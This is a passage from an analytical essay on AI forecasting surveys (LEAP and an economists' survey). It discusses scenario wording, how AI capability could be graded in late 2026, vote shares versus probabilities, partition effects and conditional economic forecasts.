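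Bundling also makes disagreements harder to interpret. Two economists might forecast different growth in the rapid world because they disagree about economics, or because only one of them is imagining capable robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and a related one that would remain even if everyone read the scenarios the same way. The rapid world has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines AI far beyond the description.

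### The dispute over the slow scenario

In November 2025, soon after LEAP published its first results, a critic argued in an online discussion that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Respondents could not choose a lower option or "none of these". The critic thought that AI with all the abilities in the slow scenario would be close to artificial general intelligence, and put the chance of reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

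The critic's best example was household robots. The slow scenario has robots doing chores by the end of 2030, but forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress in AI, at the time gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable general-purpose household robot. The comparison is inexact because the Metaculus question had stricter requirements. The robots in the slow scenario are slower than people, work only in some homes and sometimes need help.

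The critic also worried that the list would influence the answers. If the lowest of three options is called "slow", respondents may take it as the least that could reasonably happen. Wording can have large effects. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events.

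One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best match" already covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and that the panellists could understand this. More scenarios would take respondents longer and could make their answers worse. The researchers had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but that also added to the work. The researcher thought the 2023 survey mainly showed how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, and added that some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

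The researcher was right that the best-match rule covers futures slower than the slow scenario, but readers can easily misread the results. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance that AI hardly improves by 2030 and a 15% chance that it ends up close to the slow scenario. Under the rule, the forecaster should give the slow world 40%. Because the three worlds add up to 100%, a reader who takes the descriptions literally would conclude that AI is certain to reach at least the slow scenario, even though the forecaster sees a 25% chance that it will not. The researcher accepted that the published results should include the words "best match", and the institute revised its report. It also corrected a separate problem with a question that had asked for shares of the panel's vote.

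Another participant suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025, and asking separately what AI could already do. This would have given the scale a clear lower limit and shown whether two people disagreed about the future or only about the present. Disagreement about the present seems to have been a large part of the dispute, since one reader thought a description was nearly impossible by 2030 while others thought AI already met it.

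### Grading AI in December 2026

A grade for December 2026 can show how the best-match rule works on real evidence and whether the five dimensions are advancing together. It cannot settle any forecasts, because the panel will not vote until the end of 2030.

AI has gone furthest beyond the slow scenario in research, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. It is no longer true that AI systems rarely find new solutions to hard problems. Some of these models are unreleased, but a capability counts as soon as any system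 has it.

None of the scenarios mentions mathematics. Their examples of research are solar cells, fusion reactors, energy storage and cancer cures, which all require physical experiments. A proof doesn't require a laboratory, and a computer can check one much faster than a clinical trial can test a drug. If a panellist treats mathematics as a fair sample of research, the grade is rapid, because AI has solved in days or weeks problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A panellist who looks for new materials and medicines might choose moderate.

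In problem-solving, the scenarios mainly describe freelance programming jobs. One of the closest current tests is FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026. It grades AI-written changes to software by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Cognition's comparison of models. That is close to the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the eight-hour jobs, but the two figures are hard to compare because the test does not consist of eight-hour freelance jobs and maintainers may be harder to satisfy than a paying client. Professional programmers also have work rejected, so the right comparison is with their score on the same tasks, not with 100%.

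The length of tasks AI can complete suggests a higher grade. A quiz in the economists' survey gives METR's figure for August 2025, when GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes half of the time. By February 2026 the figure for the best systems was about 12 hours. If it has doubled every seven months since then, it is now about 32 hours. If it has kept doubling roughly every two and a half months, as it did between those two measurements, it is about 190 hours. The moderate scenario describes five-day jobs, which take 40 hours, so the first estimate is just below that length and the second is far above it. But both estimates assume a 50% success rate, and the moderate scenario requires AI to manage nearly all such jobs. Moderate is a reasonable grade, though a strict panellist could still choose slow.

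Creativity is harder to grade. The same quiz cites a review of studies published up to January 2025, which found no significant difference between the creative ideas of people and of AI models. It also cites a test from October 2024 in which 11,000 people tried to tell AI-generated pictures from human art. The median participant was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are old by the standards of AI, and neither tests whether a model can write a 100,000-word novel with a consistent plot and style.

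The right test for fiction would have editors read manuscripts without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them, then say which they would publish after normal editing. Publishers' actual decisions are a weaker test of capability, because they may reject an AI novel if they expect readers to dislike AI writing or are unsure who owns the copyright. Those are obstacles to adoption. Without a blind test, both slow and moderate are defensible grades.

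For agency, the software results show that AI systems can work independently on tasks much longer than the one-hour limit in the slow scenario. The moderate scenario also requires a system to handle suppliers, budgets and unexpected problems reliably for several days. Mistakes in that work, such as ordering the wrong parts, are harder to undo than a failed program, which a programmer can run again. Again, the grade could be slow or moderate.

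The evidence is clearest for robotics, because of driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, its second pause in freeway rides in 2026. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars can still use ordinary streets (*Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, Inquisitr, 2026).

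The incidents that led to the ban should affect the grade, but the ban itself should not, because the scenarios exclude the effects of regulation. The moderate scenario requires "level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere in their region of the world in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage, including roadworks. Waymo's cars also operate only in certain cities, so they would not have met this standard even without the ban. They match the slow scenario, in which self-driving cars have improved but none has reached level 5.

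Waymo's record on safety looks much better. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The rapid scenario requires cars that are 99.9% safer. If that refers to injury crashes, Waymo's rate would have to fall from about 18% of the human rate to 0.1%, a factor of about 180. A car that is much safer than a person in some cities but unable to drive in others is hard to place on the scale.

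Robotics gets a grade of slow, the lowest available, and household robots are unlikely to raise it. The moderate scenario requires robots that can load a dishwasher in any US home, as fast and as reliably as most people. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher shows that it succeeded once, perhaps in a kitchen its makers had prepared.

### How the weights change the verdict

Panellists could differ on these grades. A cautious one could grade research as moderate and everything else as slow, while a generous one could grade research as rapid, robotics as slow and the other three dimensions as moderate. If slow scores 1, moderate 2 and rapid 3, each panellist can calculate a weighted average and choose the nearest scenario.

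| Weights | Cautious grades | Generous grades |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for each dimension | 1.20, slow | 2.00, moderate |
| 70% for research, 7.5% for each of the others | 1.70, moderate | 2.63, rapid |
| 70% for robotics, 7.5% for each of the others | 1.08, slow | 1.38, slow |

With the generous grades, AI in December 2026 could match any of the three scenarios. Weights of 70% are extreme, but there are arguments for them. An economist who thinks automated research will speed up progress in every other field might give little weight to anything else. Another might think software has a limited effect while people still have to build houses, cook meals and look after the sick.

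With the generous grades, the average is 2 plus the weight on research minus the weight on robotics, so the verdict changes only if one of these weights exceeds the other by more than 50 percentage points. For today's AI, panellists' grades probably affect the verdict more than their weights do.

That could change by 2030 if software keeps improving faster than robots. Suppose AI reaches the rapid level in research, problem-solving, creativity and agency, while robotics stays at the slow level. A panellist who gives robotics a weight of 20% gets an average of 2.6 and chooses rapid. One who gives it 30% gets 2.4 and chooses moderate. The choice of scenario would then depend on a difference in weights that few people could justify.

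Because the panel votes, a few people could decide the result. If 100 panellists agreed completely about what AI can do, but 52 gave robotics a weight of 20% and 48 gave it 30%, the rapid scenario would win. If three of the 52 changed to 30%, the moderate scenario would win by 51 votes to 49. The organisers would then compare actual growth with the forecasts for the moderate world, and a forecaster who had described the economic effects of brilliant software in the rapid world would get no credit.

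### What respondents imagined

Respondents may have adjusted the scenarios. Karger and colleagues report that respondents whose written reasoning departed from the descriptions most often assumed faster progress in cognitive abilities and slower progress in robotics. Few imagined very different combinations. The researchers conclude that differences in how people interpreted the scenarios probably explain little of the disagreement between forecasters.

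This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited. The researchers do not say how many respondents departed from the scenarios, and they could not detect anyone who imagined a different world without writing about it. Even if most respondents made the same adjustment, mentally removing the best robots from the rapid scenario, their forecasts would be comparable with one another but would not apply to the world described. Someone planning for a future with excellent robots could not safely rely on them.

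The adjustment agrees with the grades for December 2026, in which research is ahead and robotics is behind. Respondents who made it may have pictured a more realistic future than the scenarios describe.

### A wording that would have avoided the problem

The simplest solution would have been to leave robotics out of the definitions. The survey would still have three worlds, but they would depend only on what AI can do with a computer, and respondents would estimate the chance of capable robots within each one. A future with brilliant software and clumsy robots would then belong to the rapid world, and respondents would have to say how likely they thought it was instead of privately adjusting the scenario.

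The other four dimensions could still advance at different speeds, so the survey would need to fix their weights in advance or use a rule without weights. For example, the panel could grade each dimension separately and take the median, using the lower of the two middle grades if they differ. For December 2026, the generous grades (one rapid, three moderate) would give moderate, and the cautious grades (one moderate, three slow) would give slow. Panellists could still disagree about the evidence, but they would not have to decide whether research matters more than fiction. The definition of the slow world should also explicitly include futures in which AI hardly improves.

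Each grade would need a clearer test, and the economists' survey contains a good example. In a separate question, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a household robot on sale by the end of 2030 could do at least four of five chores as well as the median person, succeeding in more than 99% of attempts. The chores are filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. The same robot has to do all four, so a separate machine for each chore would not count.

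Even this question has a flaw, because a robot that works perfectly would not count if regulators kept it off the market. Judges could avoid this by testing prototypes in ordinary homes, but they would need many attempts. A robot that succeeds in exactly 99% of attempts has a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row, so a perfect score on 100 attempts would prove little. To reduce that chance below 5%, the judges would have to require 299 consecutive successes at each chore.

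## Putting probabilities on the worlds

A world forecast is a set of percentages, one for each world, that add up to 100. The percentages respondents give depend on how researchers word the question, what they show respondents beforehand and how many worlds they offer.

### A question about votes

In LEAP's first round, in the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. On average, experts answered about 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The original report presented these figures as probabilities, as if the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

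The share of panellists who choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Suppose a forecaster is 51% sure that the rapid world is coming and thinks everyone will be able to tell whether it has arrived. The forecaster then expects every panellist to choose the rapid scenario if it arrives and none to choose it otherwise. The forecaster has no clear answer to give, because 51% is the mean of the two possibilities, but the forecaster is certain that the share will be either 100% or 0%.

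The best answer depends on how the organisers score it. If the penalty is the square of the error, a forecaster who is 51% sure should answer 51%. If the penalty is the size of the error, 100% is slightly better, with an average error of 49 points instead of 50. Under that rule, a forecaster who is 49% sure should answer 0%, so a two-point difference in belief would change the answer by 100 points.

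titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the problem in late 2025 by separating three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that more panellists will choose the rapid scenario than any other?
- What share of panellists will choose it?

LEAP asked respondents the question about shares, but a footnote in the report described the question about which scenario would get the most votes, and the main text treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. LEAP used the squared penalty, so a mean was the right answer, but titotal doubted that many people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were being asked. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it.

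LEAP's averages were close to 25% slow, 50% moderate and 25% rapid, but they cannot show what respondents believed. One forecaster might be certain of moderate progress but expect the panel to split in those proportions. Another might think the right scenario will be obvious to everyone, and give the three worlds those probabilities. Both would enter the same numbers, although the first sees almost no chance of the rapid scenario winning and the second sees a 25% chance.

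### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute had good reason to involve a panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and nobody could reward accurate forecasters without an agreed judge. Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, also argued that a panel separates a person's own opinions from the result. A stubborn panellist might call the world "rapid" whatever happened, but could still predict what the others would say. Respondents may also be franker about what their colleagues will think than about their own views.

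titotal accepted that some questions need a score, but replied that a single number cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. A forecaster who gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance of winning may think that progress could go either way and that the panel will judge it correctly. Another may give the same answer because they expect the panel to vote more or less at random. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Karger thought the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other evidence behind it, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest.

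Another weakness of LEAP's panel is that the forecasters are also the judges. One vote among 339 experts changes a vote share by only 0.3 percentage points, so nobody has much to gain from voting dishonestly. But people who predicted rapid progress may be quicker to see it, and many of them could lean the same way without intending to. A separate panel of judges would avoid this.

Karger and colleagues improved the question for the economists' survey by asking for the probability that each scenario would win the panel's vote. The forecaster who is 51% sure of an unmistakable rapid world can now answer 51%. The researchers also reminded respondents to consider uncertainty both about what AI will be able to do and about how far experts will disagree over it.

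The answer can still differ from the probability of rapid progress. In an example from titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened, but would also see it 20% of the time if it had not. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

Under the best-match rule, the panel's verdict defines the world, so 36% is the correct probability for the rapid world. But if a forecaster predicts economic growth in that world by imagining AI that really has the abilities in the scenario, the growth forecast applies to only 21 of the 36 percentage points. The other 15 cover futures in which the panel was mistaken and growth would probably be lower.

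titotal's solution was to ask directly for the probability of each level of progress, then for the probability of each verdict, and then for the share of panellists who would agree with the forecaster if progress really was rapid. This would show how much each respondent trusts the panel, at the cost of a longer survey.

### What the economists' survey found

Before respondents answered, Karger and colleagues showed them LEAP's preliminary averages from June 2025. The 361 experts in that sample had expected 29.8% of panellists to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. Numbers like these can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

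These figures were also a poor starting point because they were shares of a panel's votes, not probabilities. If 48% of a panel chose the moderate scenario and 30% chose the slow one, moderate would win easily. Respondents who trusted the LEAP experts should therefore have given moderate progress a probability well above 48%, but anyone who mistook the shares for probabilities would have stayed close to 48%.

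The table gives each group's average probability, with the 25th and 75th percentiles of its answers in brackets.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% (16.8–60) | 47.4% (31.5–64.5) | 14.0% (6.7–20) |
| AI experts | 38.1% (16.5–60) | 45.9% (30–60) | 16.1% (5–20) |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% (30–66) | 42.4% (30–55) | 12.6% (5–15) |
| General public | 40.8% (20–60) | 41.0% (30–55) | 18.1% (5–25) |

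The economists' average for moderate progress was within half a point of the LEAP average they had seen, as we would expect if they had anchored on it. But their average for rapid progress was eight points lower than LEAP's, and about three-quarters of them gave it 20% or less. They clearly did not just copy the numbers, though some might have gone lower without them. The researchers could have measured the effect by showing the LEAP averages to only a random half of the respondents.

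Forecasts differ much less between the groups than within them. Economists and AI experts, as groups, were only about two percentage points apart on the probability of rapid progress. But a quarter of the economists gave slow progress less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more, so few economists held a view close to their group's average of 38.6%.

How the results sound also depends on which worlds are added together. Karger and colleagues emphasise that economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61.4%, but the same economists gave slow or moderate progress a combined 86%.

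### Why LEAP's answers were different

Karger and colleagues report that when LEAP panellists took a shortened version of the survey in February 2026, the median probability of rapid progress was higher in most groups.

| | Survey | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Economists' survey | 39.9% | 50% | 10% |
| | LEAP | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| AI experts | Economists' survey | 30% | 50% | 15% |
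| | LEAP | 20% | 55% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | LEAP | 25% | 51.4% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | Economists' survey | 40.5% | 46% | 10% |
| | LEAP | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| General public | Economists' survey | 30% | 45% | 19% |
| | LEAP | 28% | 49% | 20% |

Medians can jump when only a few answers change, so they may exaggerate some of these gaps. They also don't have to add up to 100%, and the LEAP economists' medians add up to 95%. Averages avoid both problems, so they are a better choice for a world forecast.

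The gap between the two groups of economists is still large. Karger and colleagues suggest it may come from differences in who was surveyed and when. LEAP recruited economists who study AI. Of the 69 in the economists' survey, only 24 came from the group that works on AI, while 43 came from a group that studies growth and technology more broadly. Economists who chose to study AI may expect more from it. The researchers could check this by comparing the answers of the 24 with those of the 43.

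Timing could matter because some people completed the economists' survey months before the LEAP round. If news from AI companies changed people's minds in between, late respondents to the economists' survey should have given answers closer to LEAP's than early ones did. The public's medians hardly differed between the surveys, which counts a little against this explanation, although the public may follow AI less closely.

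Wording is another possible explanation, which the researchers do not discuss. LEAP's long-standing members had already answered the question about vote shares, and some may have approached the new question in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress 40%, moderate 50% and rapid 10%, and expects 70% of panellists to choose the correct scenario and 15% to choose each of the others. The expected vote share for rapid progress is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15%, or 20.5%. Confusion about the question could therefore raise an answer from 10% to about 20% without any change in the forecaster's beliefs about AI.

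The same confusion would lower the answer for slow progress only from 40% to 37%, whereas the LEAP economists' median was 25%. It would also lower the answer for moderate progress from 50% to about 43%, but their median was still 50%. The wording may have contributed to the gap, but the samples or the timing probably explain most of it.

### Later rounds of LEAP

February's figures are the latest published probabilities for the three worlds in 2030. Later rounds contain only indirect evidence of how opinions have changed.

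In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first round about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are modest, but 15% of people raised their forecasts by more than a level and 11% lowered them by more than a level.

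Progress may have been faster than the panel expected. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to treat February's probabilities as out of date, though one benchmark is not enough to determine how likely the rapid world is.

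The eighth round also suggests that experts did not mean the rapid scenario literally. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that could outperform a top-10% professional at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

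In February, the median LEAP expert had also given 20% to the rapid scenario, but by the end of 2030. That scenario requires similar mental abilities, excellent robots and a lower cost. The best-match rule can explain much of the difference, because AI can fall well short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to the moderate one. Quoting the 20% as the chance of AI that wins literary prizes and repairs plumbing therefore overstates what the experts expect.

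More recent rounds use the worlds without giving new probabilities for them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The institute published no probabilities for the worlds in the tenth round either. A reader who wants an overall figure has to use the probabilities from February, which predate the mathematical results that AI systems produced that autumn.

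### How the list of worlds changes the answer

People can give different probabilities depending on how researchers divide the future, even when the question is perfectly worded. In 2005, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported that people tend towards equal shares when they spread probability over a list of options. They start from about 50% each for two options, or 33% each for three, and then adjust too little.

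Suppose a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 15% chance, but reports a probability a quarter of the way from 15% to an equal share among the listed worlds. The table shows the reported probability of rapid progress under four different lists.

| Worlds on the list | Equal share for rapid progress | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid; not rapid | 50% | 23.8% |
| Slow; moderate; rapid | 33.3% | 19.6% |
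| No progress; slow; moderate; rapid | 25% | 17.5% |
| Slow; moderate; rapid with good robots; rapid without them | 50% | 23.8% |

Changing from two worlds to three lowers the reported probability by about four points, and splitting the rapid world in two raises it again, even though the forecaster's opinion of AI stays the same. An organiser could therefore raise the reported probability of rapid progress by describing several kinds of it.

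If the economists had the same tendency, their 14.0% average for rapid progress would reflect an underlying belief of about 7.6%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how strong the effect was in the survey. But any drift towards equal shares would mean the real belief was lower than 14.0%, since 14.0% is less than an equal share.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people usually judge an event more likely when it is "unpacked" into specific ways it could happen. "AI progress is slow because chips run short, investors lose patience, regulators intervene or something else goes wrong" covers exactly the same futures as "AI progress is slow", but the longer description reminds respondents of causes they might have forgotten. A survey that unpacked only the slow world would tend to make it look more likely.

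Some later experiments found the opposite. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examined 13 experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor in which people judged a risk less likely after seeing the probability of each way it could happen. In one, participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of an infection from a flea bite. Some also saw this 58% divided among seven kinds of flea, about 8% each. This group rated the infection less likely, although the total was the same.

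Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most people had answered close to 58%, while a small number had given very low answers. They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their ratings. Some had averaged the small probabilities instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58% total in their explanations showed no effect. The researchers conclude that the effect is real but comes at least partly from a few people who misunderstand the numbers.

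The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In Tversky and Koehler's work, people estimate the probabilities themselves, and a list reminds them of possibilities. In the flea experiments, researchers give them the probabilities, and a list of small numbers distracts some of them from the total. For AI forecasts, unpacking is therefore mainly a risk when researchers collect the probabilities, and the unlikelihood effect is mainly a risk when they publish them. A report that divides a 20% chance of rapid progress into five worlds of 4% each should also state the 20%.

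### Getting better probabilities

One remedy is to use several partitions. Organisers could randomly offer half of the respondents two worlds (rapid and not rapid) and the other half three. If answers drift towards equal shares in the way described above, the gap between the two groups' average probabilities for rapid progress is one-sixth of the drift, because 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. For example, averages of 23.8% and 19.6% differ by 4.2 points, which implies a drift of about 25% and an underlying belief of 15%.

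This needs a large sample. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points and organisers split LEAP's 706 members of the public in half, the estimate of the drift would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful. With the 69 economists, the standard error would be about 22 points, almost as large as the drift.

Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question about each world, such as "Will more panellists choose the rapid scenario than any other?" Each answer would drift towards 50%. If the answers moved a quarter of the way there, a forecaster who believes in probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15% would report 42.5%, 46.25% and 23.75%, which add up to 112.5%. With three worlds, the excess over 100% is half the drift (here, 12.5% is half of 25%), so organisers could estimate each forecaster's drift from their total.

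Organisers should undo the drift by subtracting 12.5 points from each of these answers and dividing the result by 0.75. Just scaling the answers down to total 100% would still give rapid progress 21%, well above the forecaster's real belief of 15%. Organisers should also spread the three questions through the survey, since respondents who see them together may adjust their answers to total 100% and hide the drift.

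Forecasters can also start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, which does not depend on how many worlds are on the list. In the partition based on METR's task lengths, the slow world occurs only if the doubling time is longer than about 11 months. A forecaster could check how often doubling has been that slow over two- or three-year periods, then adjust for reasons to expect a change, such as a shortage of chips. The record is too short to give more than a rough base rate. Organisers should ask for this estimate before they show anyone the scenarios or other people's forecasts.

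## Forecasting within each world

An object forecast assumes that a particular world has arrived. Assuming the rapid world means imagining we have learned that AI progress was rapid, then working out what else is probably true, rather than adding better AI to today's economy and leaving everything else as it is. Rapid progress is more likely in some circumstances than in others, so learning that it happened is also evidence about those circumstances.

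For example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Rapid AI progress has a 2% chance if the war happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Growth would normally be 2.5%, the war would lower it by 2 points, and rapid progress would raise it by 1 point. The probability of war falls to about 2% if progress is rapid and rises to about 23% if it isn't. Expected growth is therefore 3.45% with rapid progress and 2.03% without it. AI causes only 1 point of this 1.4-point gap, and the rest arises because war is less likely when progress is rapid.

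A pension fund preparing for the rapid world needs the 3.45% figure, because that is the growth it should expect there. A government deciding whether to subsidise AI research needs the 1-point figure, since a subsidy would not prevent the war.

### The estimate of 10 million lost jobs

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for around 10 million lost jobs in the United States by 2050 if progress is rapid. The labour force participation rate was 62% in February 2026. The median economist expects it to fall by 2050 to 55.0% in the rapid world and 59.2% in the slow world, where the researchers assume that AI displaces few workers. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million.

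In a footnote, they caution that rapid and slow worlds probably differ in more than AI capabilities, so the gap does not isolate the effect of AI. For instance, rapid progress may be more likely when stock markets are booming and money for data centres is easy to raise. A boom would also let some older people retire early, and the calculation would count them as workers displaced by AI.

The phrase "lost jobs" is also imprecise. Participation falls when people stop both working and looking for work, whatever their reason. One economist in the survey suggested that AI might make people so wealthy that they prefer leisure. The 11 million therefore includes people who are happy to retire, but excludes a clerk who loses a job to AI and keeps looking for another.

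The slow world also has AI, and the median economist expects workers there to use generative AI in 25% of their working hours by 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, which leaves twenty years for further progress before the 2050 forecast. The 4.2 points are therefore the difference between an economy where powerful AI arrives early and one where it may arrive later, so the estimate could be too low.

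The number is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the economists' median runs from 50% to 59% in the rapid world and from 58.4% to 60% in the slow one. The same calculation gives about 15 million people with the AI experts' medians and 5 million with the general public's.

Unlike a conditional forecast, an economic model can isolate the effect of AI. Korinek and colleagues compare each of their scenarios with an otherwise identical economy that has no AI, so AI causes the whole difference by construction. In their extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But the model leaves out political upheaval, financial crises and catastrophes. A forecast of what would actually happen in an extreme world should include these, because they may be more likely there.

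### What respondents forecast

For each quantity, Karger and colleagues gave respondents background information, past data and the rule for deciding the answer. The forecasts for the rapid world include 10th and 90th percentiles for growth, participation, unemployment, household income and wealth.

The table shows the median answers. The first five columns of numbers give the latest actual figure and the economists' forecasts, and the last two give other groups' forecasts for the rapid world. Growth rates are annual averages over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050.

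| | Latest | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional | AI experts, rapid | Superforecasters, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
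| Labour's share of income, 2030 | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Labour's share of income, 2050 | | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| Working hours that use generative AI, 2030 | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Working hours that use generative AI, 2050 | | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 33.0% |

The economists expect growth up to 2030 to be only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid world than in the slow one, whereas Murray's growth figures for the two worlds differ by 13 points. The median economist sees a 10% chance that growth in the rapid world will exceed 5.5%. For 2050, the growth rate with a 10% chance of being exceeded is 7%, still less than half of Murray's 15%.

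A quarter of the AI experts are closer to him, forecasting growth of 10% or more in the rapid world by 2050. The median AI expert forecasts 5.3%, which is faster than the average of about 4% during the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973.

Small differences in growth add up over decades. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid world than under the unconditional forecast. If workers received 45% of that larger economy instead of 50% of the smaller one, their total income would still be about 13% higher. The economists also forecast a higher median household income in the rapid world, at $100,000 in 2050 after adjusting for inflation, compared with about $93,000 under the unconditional forecast. AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists do, but they expect the median household to have about $95,000 in the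 rapid world and $96,000 unconditionally.

Economists expect wealth to be more concentrated in the rapid world, where the richest tenth of households would own 80% of it by 2050, compared with 73% in the slow world. Superforecasters expect only 75% in the rapid world. Unemployment changes less. Economists expect it to be 6% in the rapid world and 5% in the slow one for both dates, while AI experts expect 8% in the rapid world by 2050.

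LEAP's economists gave the rapid world twice the probability that economists in the main survey did, but their forecasts within it were similar, with growth of 3.0% by 2030 and participation of 55.0% by 2050. A forecaster can become more confident that rapid progress is coming without changing their mind about what it would do. LEAP's computer scientists expected larger effects, with growth of 5.0% by 2030 and participation of 50.0% by 2050. A quarter of them gave at least a 10% chance that growth in the rapid world would exceed 13.5% by 2030, so Murray's fast world has some support.

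### Why the forecasts are so moderate

The economists' most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly. Even in the rapid world, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, the median economist expects workers to use generative AI in less than a quarter of their working hours by 2030.

Even firms that adopt AI quickly may not look more productive at first. They have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and national accounts do not count much of this as investment. The costs come before the benefits, so measured productivity can stagnate before it rises. Several economists gave this as a reason to expect larger effects by 2050 than by 2030.

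Besides physical bottlenecks, economists named other trends that would offset the gains from AI. The population is ageing and immigration is falling, which reduces the number of workers however capable AI becomes. This is why participation falls even in the slow world. Economists also mentioned trade wars and climate change.

Respondents disagreed about whether people who lose work to AI would find other jobs. Many expected AI to replace workers in the short term and new occupations to make up for the lost jobs later, especially under slow or moderate progress. Others thought some people's skills would become obsolete and those people would stop looking for work.

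Some economists worried that rapid progress would cause unrest, or that humanity would lose control of AI systems. These fears are hard to see in the growth forecasts, where the median economist's 10th percentile for growth by 2050 is 1.0% in the rapid world, compared with 0.4% unconditionally. But a 10th percentile doesn't measure how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be. A growth forecast could have the same three percentiles whether its worst 5% of outcomes were recessions or the collapse of civilisation, so these forecasts could be consistent with the 5% chance of catastrophe that the median LEAP expert sees in the rapid world.

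### Anchoring on the past

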